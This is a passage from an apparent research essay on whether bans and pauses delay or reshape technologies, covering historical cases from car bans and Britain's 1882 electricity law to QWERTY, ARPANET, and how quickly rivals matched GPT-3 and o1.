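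Only 136 passenger cars were registered in the canton at the end of 1925. The number of vehicles grew tenfold within six years, and today the canton has about 126,000 cars for some 200,000 people, one of the highest rates in Switzerland. The ban had no visible effect on how many people eventually drove.

Multiplying the yearly benefit of modern cars by the 25 years of the ban would also overstate Graubünden's loss, because early cars were less useful. The canton's first car owner bought a car in 1897 and soon returned it because the local roads were unsuitable. By 1925 engineers elsewhere had made cars far more reliable, and the canton could buy them without having paid for the early ones.

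### Britain's Electric Lighting Act

Many people have accused Parliament of holding electricity back by law, though it never banned it. The Electric Lighting Act received royal assent on 18 August 1882 (Grace's Guide, *Electric Lighting Act 1882*). Under the Act, a company could get official permission to supply a district with electricity, but the local authority could buy it out after 21 years, paying only the second-hand value of the equipment and nothing for the profits the business was making. Parliament wanted to prevent the kind of monopoly that gas companies had enjoyed.

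In February 1888 the minister responsible, Sir Michael Hicks-Beach, told the House of Commons that the government had granted 81 orders and licences under the Act, 64 of them to companies. He knew of none in use, according to Hansard, the record of parliamentary debates. Britain had about 25 central power stations in 1889, while the United States had almost 2,000 in 1891, according to Shiman's *Explaining the Collapse of the British Electrical Supply Industry in the 1880s*. Parliament amended the Act in August 1888 to give companies 42 years before a forced sale, and many new supply companies promptly sold shares to the public. The timing of these share sales is the best evidence that the original Act mattered.

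As a rough calculation, suppose a power station costs 100, its equipment is worth 20 at the sale, and investors want 8 per cent a year. The station must earn about 9.6 a year if the sale comes after 21 years, compared with about 8.3 if it comes after 42. The shorter period raises the required earnings by about a sixth, which would put off some investors but not all. A company near its deadline also has little reason to expand, because an engine bought in the eighteenth year of 21 has only three years to pay for itself.

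It is hard to blame the Act because electrical shares crashed in the same year. Kennedy and Delargy (2025), in *The False Start*, find that 39 electrical ventures raised £2.2 million from the public in 1882, about half of it for Anglo-American Brush and the companies that had bought rights to its lighting system. In August, the month of the Act, the directors of Anglo-American Brush paid shareholders a special dividend out of the cash collected from those companies, and gave themselves a bonus. In December they asked the shareholders for more money to repay bank loans they had not disclosed. The shares collapsed, and for years almost nobody would lend to an electrical company or buy its shares.

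Kennedy and Delargy conclude that the Act discouraged investment but that determined companies could get round it. The local authorities' powers covered the streets, so a company in Liverpool ran its wires over the roofs. It began in 1883 without official permission and grew every year until the city bought it in 1896 for £405,000. Councils bought 17 such companies before 1914, only one of them compulsorily. Investors in the 17 earned an average of 11.1 per cent a year, which suggests the fear of a forced sale at scrap value was misplaced.

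But those returns come only from companies that went ahead. They would also have been high if the Act had deterred everyone except the owners of the best projects. *Shorting the Future?* (2020), an earlier paper by Kennedy and Delargy, has a similar limit. It used share prices to find that regulation had an "imperceptible impact" on the industry's launch in 1882. Share prices can show what investors thought of existing companies, but not how many more companies would have been founded without the regulation.

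Cheap gas may also have slowed the adoption of electric lighting in Britain. In 1883 British gas cost about 65 cents per thousand cubic feet, while American gas still cost $1.77 in 1886. Shiman is wary of explaining the difference by price alone, because Americans bought electric street lighting for its quality. Most American cities that adopted it seem to have paid 5 to 40 per cent more than gas would have cost.

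The Act probably caused part of a six-year delay, and the crash at least as much. The damage to British manufacturers lasted longer. When electrification picked up, Britain had few strong makers of electrical equipment, and Kennedy and Delargy think this made the work slower and more expensive. A short stop can therefore do lasting harm to a country's firms even if its households soon catch up.

### Firearms in Tokugawa Japan

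The most famous story of a country abandoning a technology is about guns in Japan. Portuguese traders brought matchlock guns there in 1543. Japanese smiths copied them within a few years, and by the 1570s warlords used thousands of them in battle. The Tokugawa family then united the country and ruled it from 1603 to 1868. *Giving Up the Gun* (1979), by the American writer Noel Perrin, describes how the Japanese went back to the sword. Perrin thought the samurai, the hereditary warriors, disliked a weapon that let a farmer kill a skilled swordsman, and that the government used its control of gunsmiths to reduce production. *Paths Untaken* (2022), an essay by the legal scholar Matthijs Maas on Verfassungsblog, lists the case as a 250-year ban.

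Historians of Japan have doubted this account. David Howell's 2009 article *The Social Life of Firearms in Tokugawa Japan* describes a countryside with many guns, which farmers used to kill or drive off the wild boar and deer that ate their crops. The government registered guns and limited who could use them and for what. Warlords also kept guns in their armouries. War largely stopped, which removed most of the reason to improve guns. After American warships arrived in 1853, the government and its rivals bought modern rifles as fast as they could.

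Tokugawa Japan restricted guns while it was at peace, which is much less surprising than a nation of warriors renouncing them. Its rulers could let their weapons fall two centuries behind because no foreign army threatened them, and they began to catch up once one did. This fits Dafoe's idea that competition between states forces them to adopt technologies.

### Nuclear power

American utilities ordered about 250 reactors and cancelled nearly half of them, including every one ordered in the second half of the 1970s. New orders then stopped for about 30 years, but utilities finished dozens of the reactors they had already ordered in the 1980s, and nuclear power has supplied about a fifth of American electricity for most of the years since. The two reactors that ended the gap in orders, at the Vogtle plant in Georgia, began commercial service in 2023 and 2024, years late and at a cost of more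 than $30 billion.

Utilities made most of these cancellations themselves, because demand for electricity grew more slowly than they had expected while interest rates and building costs rose. They burned coal instead, and later gas. Supporters of nuclear power argue that regulators caused much of the increase in cost by changing safety rules while reactors were under construction. Both explanations are probably true, and nobody has cleanly separated their effects. Nuclear power could clearly work on a large scale in a country that wanted it enough. France, which standardised its designs and had little coal or gas of its own, built more than 50 reactors and has got most of its electricity from them since the 1980s.

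Germany's decision to close its nuclear reactors was political. In 2000 the government agreed with the utilities to close them gradually, but in 2010 a new government extended their lives. By one estimate, the extension was worth about €73 billion in extra profits to the energy companies. After an earthquake and tsunami caused meltdowns at Japan's Fukushima plant in March 2011, Germany shut eight of its 17 reactors that year and set the end of 2022 as the deadline for the rest. When Russia cut off gas supplies in 2022, the government let the last three run until 15 April 2023.

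Reactors supplied about 22 per cent of German electricity in 2010, before the government phased them out by law. The economists Stephen Jarvis, Olivier Deschênes and Akshaya Jha estimated in 2019 that power from coal and imports had mostly filled the gap up to 2017, at a cost of about $12 billion a year. Most of that cost came from early deaths caused by dirtier air. The total was about 0.3 per cent of Germany's national income, though the harm to people who breathed the dirtier air was large. The share was small for a country that had lost about a tenth of its generation by 2017, because other power stations could replace the reactors.

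### Editing human embryos

Germline editing means changing the DNA of an egg, sperm or embryo, so that the resulting person can pass the change on to their children. The gene-editing tool CRISPR made this fairly easy from about 2013. In November 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls whose genes he had edited to make them resistant to HIV. Scientists around the world condemned the experiment, and in December 2019 a Chinese court sentenced him to three years in prison. In 2020 the bioethicist Françoise Baylis and colleagues found 96 countries with relevant policies. Of these, 75 prohibited using edited embryos to start a pregnancy, five of them with exceptions, and none expressly allowed it.

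The stop has held well since then, but few people have had a strong reason to break it. Most couples who risk passing on a serious disease can have doctors create several embryos, test them and implant a healthy one. Editing can also cause unintended changes elsewhere in the DNA that doctors could not undo. A safer method that offered parents taller or cleverer children would make the agreement much harder to keep. Investors already see some promise in the technique, and in 2025 an American start-up called Preventive raised about $30 million to research its safety.

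### What ended the stops and what kept them in place

| Case | Who stopped it | What people used instead | How long it held | Why it ended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Woosung railway | Qing government, 1877 | Boats, carts and porters | 21 years on that route | Officials wanted railways under Chinese control |
| Cars in Prince Edward Island | Provincial legislature, 1908 | Horses and trains | 11 years, with gaps from 1913 | War and cheaper cars |
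| Cars in Graubünden | Cantonal government in 1900, then its voters | Horses and trains | 25 years | War, postal buses and fear of losing tourists |
| British electricity supply | Parliament and a share crash, 1882 | Gas lighting | About six years, incompletely | Parliament gave companies longer before a forced sale |
| Guns in Japan | Tokugawa government, seventeenth century | Swords for samurai, while farmers kept guns | About 250 years, as regulation | Foreign warships and civil war |
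| New American reactors | Mostly the utilities, from the mid-1970s | Coal, then gas | About 30 years between orders | Federal support, for very few reactors |
| German reactors | Government, by 2023 | Coal, imports, wind and sun | Still in force | |
| Germline editing | Laws in most countries with a policy | Testing embryos | Still in force, with one known breach | |

These cases fairly support the view that a ban in one place mostly causes a delay. The two car bans and the removal of the Woosung railway were all reversed within 25 years. Prince Edward Island's ban hardly affected carmakers, and islanders could see cars in use whenever they travelled. But the bans that ended may be better known than the ones that lasted. A car ban that lapsed after 25 years makes a funny story, whereas few people outside Michigan think about Mackinac Island, which still bans cars and uses its quiet streets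 to attract tourists.

Governments have stopped technologies for long periods even when they were profitable, though weak profits make this easier. Germany closed its nuclear reactors even though their owners stood to make billions from keeping them open. European governments stopped approving new genetically modified crops in the late 1990s, even though seed companies stood to profit from selling them there. Approvals later resumed, but European farmers plant only about 0.1 million hectares of these crops, compared with more than 70 million in the United States.

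Good substitutes matter more in these cases. Horses could do the work of the few early cars well enough until the war took the horses away, and then both car bans began to weaken. Europeans can grow ordinary crops and import modified soya to feed their animals. Germany can buy French nuclear electricity. Trade makes it easier for a country to refuse a technology, because its people can still enjoy some of the benefits, but it also makes the refusal less complete than it looks.

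A ban needs support across many places as well as strong local support. More than 90 per cent of voters in Prince Edward Island wanted cars off the roads in 1913, but the ban was gone six years later. Most countries with a policy on germline editing oppose it, so a scientist who wants to try it has few reputable places to do so. Even wide agreement can fail if nobody checks that countries are complying. The Soviet Union signed the 1972 treaty banning biological weapons and then secretly expanded its programme.

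Eight cases are too few to show which feature matters most, especially because the features tend to occur together. A technology with good substitutes is usually less profitable, and a ban on it is easier to agree on.

### Surveys of restraint

Maas looked at many more cases. He wanted to answer people who assume that nobody can hold back a technology with great strategic value, and he thought history contained a surprising number of counterexamples. Some were long delays with no clear decision behind them. English inventors neglected mechanised sawmills for centuries because they wrongly believed that Parliament had outlawed them. Others were deliberate. Of the 31 to 38 nuclear weapons programmes that states began or considered, governments abandoned most. Treaties ended American attempts to control the weather during the Vietnam War, and the physicist Edward Teller's plan for a 10-gigaton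 bomb, about 670,000 times as powerful as the one dropped on Hiroshima, never got beyond paper. (His list also includes OGAS, a Soviet plan for a national computer network.)

He argued that people underestimate restraint because they remember the weapons that states built and forget the ones they didn't. The same survivorship bias that makes people overestimate how often technologies last also makes them overestimate how often states build whatever they can.

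AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, has made a similar list of "resisted technological temptations", technologies that people declined to pursue for a long time despite seemingly strong incentives. The list includes nuclear power. It also includes geoengineering, which means deliberately cooling the planet, for example by spraying reflective particles into the upper atmosphere. No treaty explicitly forbids all such research, but opposition from activists and some scientists has stopped even small outdoor experiments. Another example is human challenge trials, in which researchers deliberately infect volunteers to test a vaccine. These trials can give answers faster than waiting for people to catch a disease, but ethical rules have made them rare.

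Ordinary regulators and public disapproval held back challenge trials and geoengineering while other industries carried on. These cases are evidence against the common fear that only a global police state could hold back a valuable technology. However, most of the evidence concerns pauses of about 50 years or less, so it is little help in judging whether anyone could maintain a pause for centuries.

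Neither list shows how often restraint succeeds, because Maas and AI Impacts looked for cases of restraint and did not count failed attempts to stop a technology. Calculating a success rate would require counting all attempts, including the one by the noble landowners who blocked the London and Birmingham Railway for a year.

### Restraint or failure

Critics object that many of the listed technologies were simply bad ideas. The distinction is easier to see with numbers. Suppose a project costs $C$, has a probability $p$ of working, and is worth $V$ to its owner if it works. Let $H$ be the weight the owner gives to everything else, such as danger to other people, a treaty or public anger. The owner shows restraint only if

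$$pV - C > 0 \quad \text{and} \quad pV - C - H < 0$$

so that the project was worth doing for its own rewards, and the other considerations stopped it. If a project costs 100 and has a 30 per cent chance of being worth 500, its expected gain is 50, and an owner who gives the danger a weight of 60 shows restraint by dropping it. If the chance is only 15 per cent, the project has an expected loss of 25, and the owner would have dropped it anyway.

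Several of Maas's cases look like the second kind. He says the United States abandoned Project West Ford, a plan to bounce radio signals off a belt of copper needles in orbit. In fact, the United States put the needles up in 1963 and they worked, but communications satellites soon did the job better. Nuclear-powered aircraft were heavy and expensive as well as dangerous, and long-range missiles took over much of their purpose. Maas accepts that people stopped some technologies because they thought them unworkable, too costly or redundant. He replies that in a few other cases the reasons do seem to have been risk, treaties or public pressure, and that observers are too quick to decide afterwards that an abandoned technology could never have worked.

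Nobody can observe $p$ and $V$ for something that was never built, but they are much easier to judge when somebody else went ahead. Cars worked in Zurich while Graubünden refused them, French utilities ran reactors while Germany closed its own, and American farmers made money from modified crops. These cases are therefore better evidence of restraint than the unbuilt weapons, but they cannot show that anyone can keep a technology from existing, because the rest of the world got it. The costs critics cite may themselves come partly from restraint. If regulators made American reactors expensive, a utility that cancelled one to save money was responding to somebody else's decision to hold nuclear power back.

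Maas was cautious about what this means for AI. He thought countries or institutions most often held back on their own when a technology took long, uncertain development with nothing to sell along the way, when one institution controlled the work, or when the public disliked the technology. He found these features absent or weaker in AI. He also thought AI lacked many of the features that helped states agree to ban certain weapons.

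He published this in August 2022, three months before ChatGPT. AI companies have since found plenty to sell while developing the technology, so the first feature fits AI even less than it did then. The second still doesn't fit, because many companies and countries build AI. Only public dislike has grown. Voters in many American towns backed limits on data centres in November 2026, but they can still use a chatbot that runs in another state, just as Germans can still buy French electricity.

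## When an early choice fixes the form a technology takes

Prince Edward Islanders who bought cars after 1919 got the same cars as everyone else, because factories elsewhere had kept making them throughout the island's ban. A stop can change the form a technology takes if it reaches the people who are still working out its design. Others may provide the same function a few years later in another form, which the world may then keep for a century.

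Path dependence is the way early, sometimes accidental, choices shape which version of a technology prevails. Lock-in occurs when switching to another version becomes too costly. Paul David, the historian of the dynamo, made these ideas famous with *Clio and the Economics of QWERTY* (1985), an article about typewriters. He names three conditions that lead to lock-in: the parts of a system have to fit one another, each user gains when others choose the same version, and people can't recover the money or training they have put into one version.

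### How a small lead can decide a contest

An urn model illustrates why early events matter so much. The urn starts with one red ball and one white ball. Someone draws a ball at random, returns it with another of the same colour, and repeats the process. Each red ball represents a person who has adopted the red version of a technology, which makes the next person more likely to adopt it too.

If the urn holds $r$ red balls out of $n$, the chance of drawing red is $r/n$, so each draw adds $r/n$ of a red ball on average. The expected share of red after the draw is

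$$\frac{r + r/n}{n + 1} = \frac{r(n+1)}{n(n+1)} = \frac{r}{n}$$

which is the share before the draw. The current share is therefore always the best forecast of the final one. At the start the forecast is one half. Drop in one extra red ball before the first draw, and it becomes two thirds. After a thousand draws the urn holds 1,002 balls. If 501 of them are red, the same extra ball moves the forecast from 50 per cent to 50.05 per cent. The ball has more than 300 times as much effect at the start.

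Averages don't show how much the results vary. An urn that starts with one ball of each colour is equally likely to settle at any share of red. Adding one extra red ball at the start raises the chance that red ends up with the majority from 50 to 75 per cent. Adding it after a thousand draws that split evenly raises the chance only to about 51 per cent.

Both colours survive in this urn, but the economist Brian Arthur was interested in markets where one version takes everything. In his *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events* (1983), two kinds of buyer arrive in random order. In a numerical example that Puffert's *Path Dependence* adapts from Arthur's later work, half the buyers get a value of 10 from version A and 8 from version B, and the other half get the reverse. Every ten earlier sales of a version add 1 to its value for everyone.

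While sales of A and B are close, buyers follow their own tastes and the lead shifts at random. Once A is more than 20 sales ahead, even people who prefer B choose A, and B never sells again. Winning back the people who prefer B would take a subsidy of a little over 0.5 per buyer when A leads by 25, and more than 18 when A leads by 200.

Neither version in that example is better for everybody, but in other cases the market can settle on the worse technology. *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (Arthur, 1989) gives a case in which A is worth 10 at first and gains 1 with every ten sales, while B is worth 4 and gains 3. Every buyer picks A because it is worth more at the time. After 90 sales A is worth 19, but B would have been worth 31 if everyone had bought it instead.

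The economists Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis replied that the owner of B could make money by preventing this. The owner would have to compensate only the first 20 buyers, paying about 63 in total, and could raise the price later. That is a good answer when somebody owns the better version and knows it is better. Puffert points out that people choosing between young technologies usually don't know which is better, and many standards have no owner.

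### Keyboards, track and coal wagons

The standard typewriter keyboard, known as QWERTY after its first six letters, dates from the early 1870s. Christopher Sholes, a Milwaukee printer, rearranged the keys partly because his machine's metal arms jammed when a typist struck keys in quick succession. Other makers soon had mechanisms that didn't jam, and only about 5,000 QWERTY machines existed in America in 1880. But when touch typing arrived in the late 1880s, instructors taught it first on QWERTY. Offices bought the machines that typists could use, and learners chose the layout that offices had. Makers could change their keys cheaply, but typists could not easily retrain, so makers adopted QWERTY, and it was the standard by about 1900.

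David thought the industry had settled on the wrong system. August Dvorak had patented a rival layout in 1932, and US Navy experiments in the 1940s had apparently shown that retraining typists on it paid for itself within ten days. Liebowitz and Margolis concluded in *The Fable of the Keys* (1990) that QWERTY was about as good as any alternative, and their article *Typing Errors*, published in the magazine *Reason* in 1996, describes the faults of the Navy study. Fourteen typists who switched to Dvorak's layout became 75 per cent faster, while 18 who got more practice on QWERTY became 28 per cent faster. But the Navy measured the Dvorak group's gain from its first test to its last, and the QWERTY group's from the average of its first four tests to the average of its last four. Averaging the first four tests alone cut the QWERTY group's measured gain by almost half. Dvorak, who held the patent,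 reportedly ran the experiment himself.

In the mid-1950s a US government agency commissioned a more careful test. Ten typists needed well over 25 days of practice, at four hours a day, to type as fast on Dvorak's layout as they had on QWERTY. After that they improved more slowly than a matched group who had stayed with QWERTY.

Liebowitz and Margolis clearly won the argument about the ten days. They did less damage to David's account of how QWERTY prevailed because, as Puffert notes, they never dealt with his point about typing instruction. Kay's *Separating Myth from Probability* (2011) reports evidence from probability theory and electronic searches that supports David and Arthur. The remaining dispute is about the size of the Dvorak layout's advantage. Studies that Liebowitz and Margolis cite put it at 2 to 6 per cent at most, and the ergonomist Donald Norman puts it at about 10 per cent.

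If switching layouts makes a typist 5 per cent faster, someone who types for four hours a day would save about 11 minutes a day and take roughly two years to recover 100 hours of retraining. An employer whose typists might leave within two years had little reason to pay for the retraining. The standard layout seems to have won partly by accident, but it has probably slowed typists only a little.

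Railways are a more expensive example. George Stephenson laid the Liverpool and Manchester line with rails 4 feet 8½ inches apart because he had used that width on coal tramways near Newcastle. His rivals for the contract had proposed 5 feet 6 inches. Engineers have mostly favoured a wider gauge than Stephenson's, yet more than half of the world's railways still use his. Britain also kept its small, outdated coal wagons until after the Second World War. Puffert cites an estimate that replacing them would have brought society a return of about 24 per cent. The collieries owned most of the wagons but the savings would have gone to the railways, so neither had enough reason to act alone. After the government nationalised both industries, they replaced the wagons quickly.

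### Nuclear reactors

Most power reactors are light-water reactors, in which ordinary water cools the fuel and slows the neutrons that keep the reaction going. At first, gas-cooled designs looked more likely to dominate, partly because they suited governments that wanted plutonium for bombs. Nuclear Engineering International's *Pressuring light water* describes how Admiral Hyman Rickover, who ran the US Navy's reactor programme, pressed for light water in submarines. The Navy also tried a reactor cooled by liquid sodium in the USS Seawolf, but it was less reliable. Power companies could then buy a design that the Navy had already paid to develop, and the American government was in a hurry to show off peaceful uses of nuclear energy.

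In *Nuclear Power Reactors*, the economist Robin Cowan applies Arthur's theory to this history. Cowan argues that light water dominates largely because it was adopted early and developed heavily, although engineers consider it inferior to other designs. Nobody can fully test that claim, since no rival has had the same amount of money and experience.

Some countries tried the alternatives. Britain built gas-cooled reactors for decades, some of them very late and over budget, and then chose light water for the last station it opened in the twentieth century. France abandoned its own gas-cooled design for light water in 1969. Cowan's theory can explain both decisions, because each country could draw on American experience with light water, but they also fit the simpler explanation that gas cooling was worse. Canada's heavy-water reactors have worked well enough to show that at least one alternative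 was practical. If the US Navy had cancelled its submarine reactors in 1950, the world would very probably still have had nuclear power, with a different mix of fuel, waste and accident risks.

### Early electric cars

The first American census of car manufacturers, for 1900, counted 1,681 steam cars, 1,575 electric cars and 936 with internal combustion engines. Two years later the petrol cars were ahead, and by 1914 electric cars had almost vanished from the market.

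The economic historians Josef Taalbi and Hana Nielsen blame the electric car's early loss to petrol on a lack of power lines. *The role of energy infrastructure in shaping early adoption* (Taalbi and Nielsen, 2021) uses data on more than 36,000 car models to estimate how access to electricity affected the kind of car that manufacturers chose to build. In its simulations, grids that spread 15 or 20 years earlier would have tipped the balance towards electric cars, especially in cities. Bakker (2021), in *Infrastructure killed the electric car*, puts the electric share in the twenty-year scenario at 68 to 79 per cent. The most likely result would have been a mixed system, with electric cars in town and petrol cars for touring.

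An obvious objection is that batteries were bad. A kilogram of petrol holds about 12 kilowatt-hours of energy, and a kilogram of lead-acid battery holds perhaps 0.03. Even if an early engine wasted 85 per cent of its fuel and an electric motor wasted a fifth of its charge, petrol would still deliver about 75 times as much useful energy per kilogram. Rhodes (2014), in *Car Wars*, says an early electric car could go 40 to 60 miles on good, flat roads and then needed many hours of charging. Scientific American's *The New Deal Came Too Late for Electric Vehicles* gives Taalbi and Nielsen's figure, an average of about 90 miles in the 1910s. The figures may differ because makers measured range in easier conditions than drivers met. Either range was enough for a day in town but too short for touring.

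Other accounts give more weight to taste. Many women liked electric cars because they were quiet and easy to start, and Henry Ford's wife drove one, but men bought most cars and wanted power. Taste is hard to separate from battery limits, since batteries could not provide the power and range that men wanted. Electric delivery trucks lasted into the 1920s, and electric forklifts and golf carts are still common. All of these stay close to a charger, which also suggests that the battery mattered more than taste.

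Later history also counts against the power-line explanation. Most American homes had electricity by the early 1930s, but the electric car did not come back. Taalbi and Nielsen answer that the industry had locked itself into petrol by the 1910s, which is plausible, because by then it had filling stations, mechanics and Ford's production line. But when electric cars did return in large numbers, nearly every home had had power for half a century. Better batteries brought them back, with help from subsidies and pollution rules. With earlier power lines, electric cars might well have dominated the cities for some decades, but they would not have dominated the countryside.

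### The internet without ARPANET

The internet is a data network, which lets computers send one another digital messages over long distances. It is also an open network, so anybody can connect a computer and offer a service to everyone else without asking the owners of the lines. People who say the internet was bound to happen usually have evidence only about data networks in general, not about open ones.

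The internet grew out of ARPANET, which the US Defense Department's research agency, ARPA, started in 1969 to link computers at universities and laboratories. ARPANET used packet switching, which cuts messages into small blocks that share the same lines. Paul Baran in the United States and Donald Davies in Britain had each thought of it independently in the 1960s. In the early 1970s the network had only a few dozen sites and would have been easy to stop. Congress had recently told the Defense Department to pay only for research with a military purpose, and AT&T, the American telephone monopoly, turned the network down when ARPA offered it.

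If Congress had closed ARPANET in 1972, companies and governments would still have had data networks within a few years, because airlines and banks already sent data over leased lines and telephone companies were planning networks of their own. In 1976 the telephone companies agreed on a standard called X.25, and France opened a national network based on it in 1978. Some of the people behind X.25 had learned from ARPANET, so these networks might have arrived later without it, but probably by no more than five years.

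In X.25, the telephone companies' approach, the network set up a connection between two machines and guaranteed that the data would arrive in order, and the companies charged for the service. Under the internet's protocols, the rules its computers use to communicate, the network only passes packets along, and the computers at each end resend whatever gets lost. A student can therefore try out a new idea by writing a program for two computers, while on a telephone company's network the student might first have to persuade the company to carry it.

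Minitel, in France, was an example of what the telephone companies' version could be like. In 1982 the French telephone administration began giving households a small Minitel terminal in place of a paper directory. By the mid-1990s France had more than six million terminals and some 25,000 services, including train tickets, banking and erotic chat. Minitel was useful and popular, and it lasted until 2012. But the administration ran the gateway between users and services, billed callers by the minute and kept a share of the money. Outside businesses could sell through Minitel, but on the administration's terms.

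The best evidence that an open design could have come from elsewhere is Cyclades, a French research network that Louis Pouzin began building in 1972. Pouzin made the computers at the ends of the network responsible for reliable delivery. The American engineers Vinton Cerf and Robert Kahn drew on that idea for the protocol they published in 1974, which became the basis of the internet. However, Pouzin had studied ARPANET before he began, so Cyclades was not fully independent of it. The French government cut off Cyclades' funding in the late 1970s and backed the telephone administration's network instead. Somebody would probably have had the idea without ARPANET, but it is much less clear that anybody would have paid to keep a network based on it running for twenty years.

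An open network might also have come from a committee. From 1977 the International Organization for Standardization worked on OSI, a set of rules intended to let computers from any maker communicate. European governments supported it, and in 1990 the American government began to require it in the systems it bought. OSI lost because its rules were complicated and products came slowly, while the internet's protocols had been running on ARPANET since 1983 and came free with a popular version of the Unix operating system. Without that competitor, OSI would have had time to mature. It included both the telephone companies' method of sending data and one like the internet's, because supporters of the two methods couldn't agree, and either method could have come to dominate.

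The Soviet Union's failure to build a national computer network is a reason not to assume that useful networks get built on their own. In 1962 the mathematician Viktor Glushkov proposed what became OGAS, a network of computer centres across the country that would help to plan the economy. He had able engineers and a government that believed in planning. But the finance ministry and the statistical administration each feared that the other would control the network, and in October 1970 the Politburo refused to pay for all of it. It instead approved separate computer systems for factories and ministries, most of which could not exchange data. Benjamin Peters, in his history *How Not to Network a Nation* (2016), blames rivalry between institutions more than backward technology. Even if OGAS had succeeded, it would have been a network for administrators, so it is not evidence that an open network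 would have appeared without the Americans.

Closing ARPANET in 1972 would therefore have had little effect on when people got data networks, but possibly a large effect on what kind they got. An open network based on OSI or a successor to Cyclades, arriving perhaps ten years late, seems about as likely an outcome as separate national networks like Minitel with expensive links between them. An estimate of the harm based only on the delay would miss most of it.

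### Barring commercial traffic in the 1990s

In the late 1980s the National Science Foundation, a government agency, owned the main American backbone of the internet and allowed its use only for research and education. Congress loosened that rule in 1992, and the agency retired the backbone in 1995. Keeping the old rule would have changed little, because private companies had already built their own lines and, in 1991, set up a place to exchange traffic.

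A law against commercial traffic on any network that used the internet's protocols would have been a much bigger step. Americans who wanted to shop or read the news online would have gone to America Online, CompuServe or Prodigy, subscription services whose owners decided what appeared on them. Shops and newspapers would have followed them there. Even without such a law, Microsoft designed a service of this kind, launched in 1995, before it shifted towards the web.

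But more than a million computers were on the internet by the end of 1992, and many were outside the United States. The web came from CERN, a physics laboratory near Geneva, which in April 1993 gave up its rights so that anyone could use the software. By then an American ban would have had trouble displacing the open network, much as the mix of balls in the urn is hard to change after many draws. A ban might have held back American online business for years and let another country take the lead, but it would probably have had to last a long time to replace the open network with a closed one.

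The internet's openness did not prevent lock-in to services built on it. The Santa Fe Institute's profile *W. Brian Arthur* describes Facebook's victory over MySpace and Google's over Yahoo as standard examples of increasing returns, and adds that the winner need not be the best. Users can leave Facebook or Google without leaving the internet, a freedom Minitel's users didn't have.

### Collingridge's dilemma

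David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, explained in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980) why it is hard for governments to make these early choices well. While a technology is young, people can change it easily but don't know what effects it will have. By the time they know, it has gained what Thomas Hughes called momentum and is hard to change. This is now called Collingridge's dilemma.

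Arthur's example has the same difficulty. A regulator comparing the two versions at the start would see that A was worth 10 and B only 4, and would choose A, as the buyers did. In 1972 an official who wanted the best data network for the public could reasonably have backed the telephone companies, which had the money and the customers.

Collingridge advised giving up on accurate prediction and favouring choices that people can correct later, such as keeping several versions in use. But users then lose the benefits of a common standard. By the 1870s North American railways had six gauges in wide use, and Puffert thinks such diversity wasted far more than the choice of a slightly narrow gauge did.

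People also often know more about a technology's harms early on than the dilemma suggests. American companies began adding lead to petrol in 1923 to stop engines from knocking. The next year, some workers who made the additive died of lead poisoning, and in 1925 doctors warned a government conference that exhaust fumes could poison the public. An official committee found no good grounds for a ban and asked for more research. By the 1970s, when the evidence of harm was much stronger, car makers and refineries had built their products around leaded fuel. The United States did not completely remove it from road vehicles until 1996, and Algeria, the last country to sell it for cars, stopped in 2021.

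## What past interruptions of AI have changed

We can't test what would have happened if ARPANET had closed in 1972, but people have measured what happened when someone interrupted AI or overtook its leaders. OpenAI has twice released a kind of model that no rival was offering, and the time rivals took to match it gives a rough idea of how long the world would have waited for such a model if OpenAI had stopped. Governments have also cut people off from AI products, as Italy did in 2023 and the United States did in 2026. AI's earlier slumps, such as the one that ended the market for Lisp machines, are less useful as evidence because customers and funders left by choice.

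### How long rivals took to match GPT-3

In May 2020 OpenAI published GPT-3, a language model with 175 billion parameters, the numbers a model learns during training. It could write plausible articles and attempt new tasks after seeing a few examples. In *Understanding the diffusion of large language models*, a 2022 report for the research organisation Rethink Priorities, Ben Cottier traced how similar models spread.

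Within seven months of GPT-3's publication, DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory in London, had a better model, Gopher. Few outsiders knew, because DeepMind delayed its paper by about nine months. In May 2022, 23 months after GPT-3, Meta finished the first successful deliberate reproduction of it and let researchers apply for a copy. EleutherAI, an independent collective, had tried to reproduce it and failed. So if OpenAI had closed just after publishing GPT-3, a company as rich as DeepMind would still have had such a model by the end of 2020, but a university would have waited about two years for one.

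Copying GPT-3 cost much less than developing it. Cottier estimates that the computing for the final training run cost about $12 million for GPT-3 and $1.7 million for Meta's copy. Including failed attempts and preliminary experiments, the totals were about $49 million and $6 million. Meta needed a core team of 11 people, compared with OpenAI's 25. Much of the saving came from newer Nvidia chips, which could be up to six times as efficient. Still, as far as Cottier could tell, every such model in those two years came from a company with more than $10 million and a focus on machine learning, or from a partnership with one.

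All these figures describe a world in which OpenAI had already published its work. Google and DeepMind had the computers, data and engineers for a model like GPT-3 before 2020, but Cottier thinks they did not know how useful it would be or how predictably language models improve with size. He guesses that if OpenAI had kept its papers secret, another developer would have either developed a model as capable as GPT-3 or discovered the scaling laws behind it (which relate a model's performance to its size, data and computing) about six months later. His 90 per cent range is one to 18 months.

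A rival that had discovered only the scaling laws would still have had to build the model. If that took seven months, the most it took DeepMind, the total delay would have been 13 months. Stopping OpenAI before it published would therefore have delayed models like GPT-3 by between six months and a year or so. This estimate is one researcher's judgement, and in the companion post *Drivers of large language model diffusion*, Cottier expects later models to spread differently.

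### From o1 to R1

OpenAI released a preview of o1 on 12 September 2024. It was the first widely available reasoning model, one trained to work through a problem at length before answering. OpenAI did not explain the training in detail and hid most of the model's working from users. On 20 January 2025, 130 days later, the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, an open-weight reasoning model, with a paper on how it made the model. An article listed in *Open-weight models*, a collection by the research group Epoch AI, describes R1 as rivalling o1 at one-thirtieth of the cost.

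DeepSeek released its reasoning model four months after o1, less than a fifth of the time Meta took to reproduce GPT-3. That short gap probably overstates how much DeepSeek learned from o1, because DeepSeek had published work on a closely related training method in February 2024, seven months before o1 came out, and previewed its reasoning model in November. The case looks partly like copying and partly like the simultaneous inventions on Merton's lists.

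A model can also score about as well as another on tests without being a usable substitute for it. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, say that nobody used R1 for economically valuable work. They think this has changed with GLM 5.3 and Kimi K3, Chinese open models from 2026 that can do many of the coding tasks on which Anthropic built its revenue.

### How far open-weight models trail now

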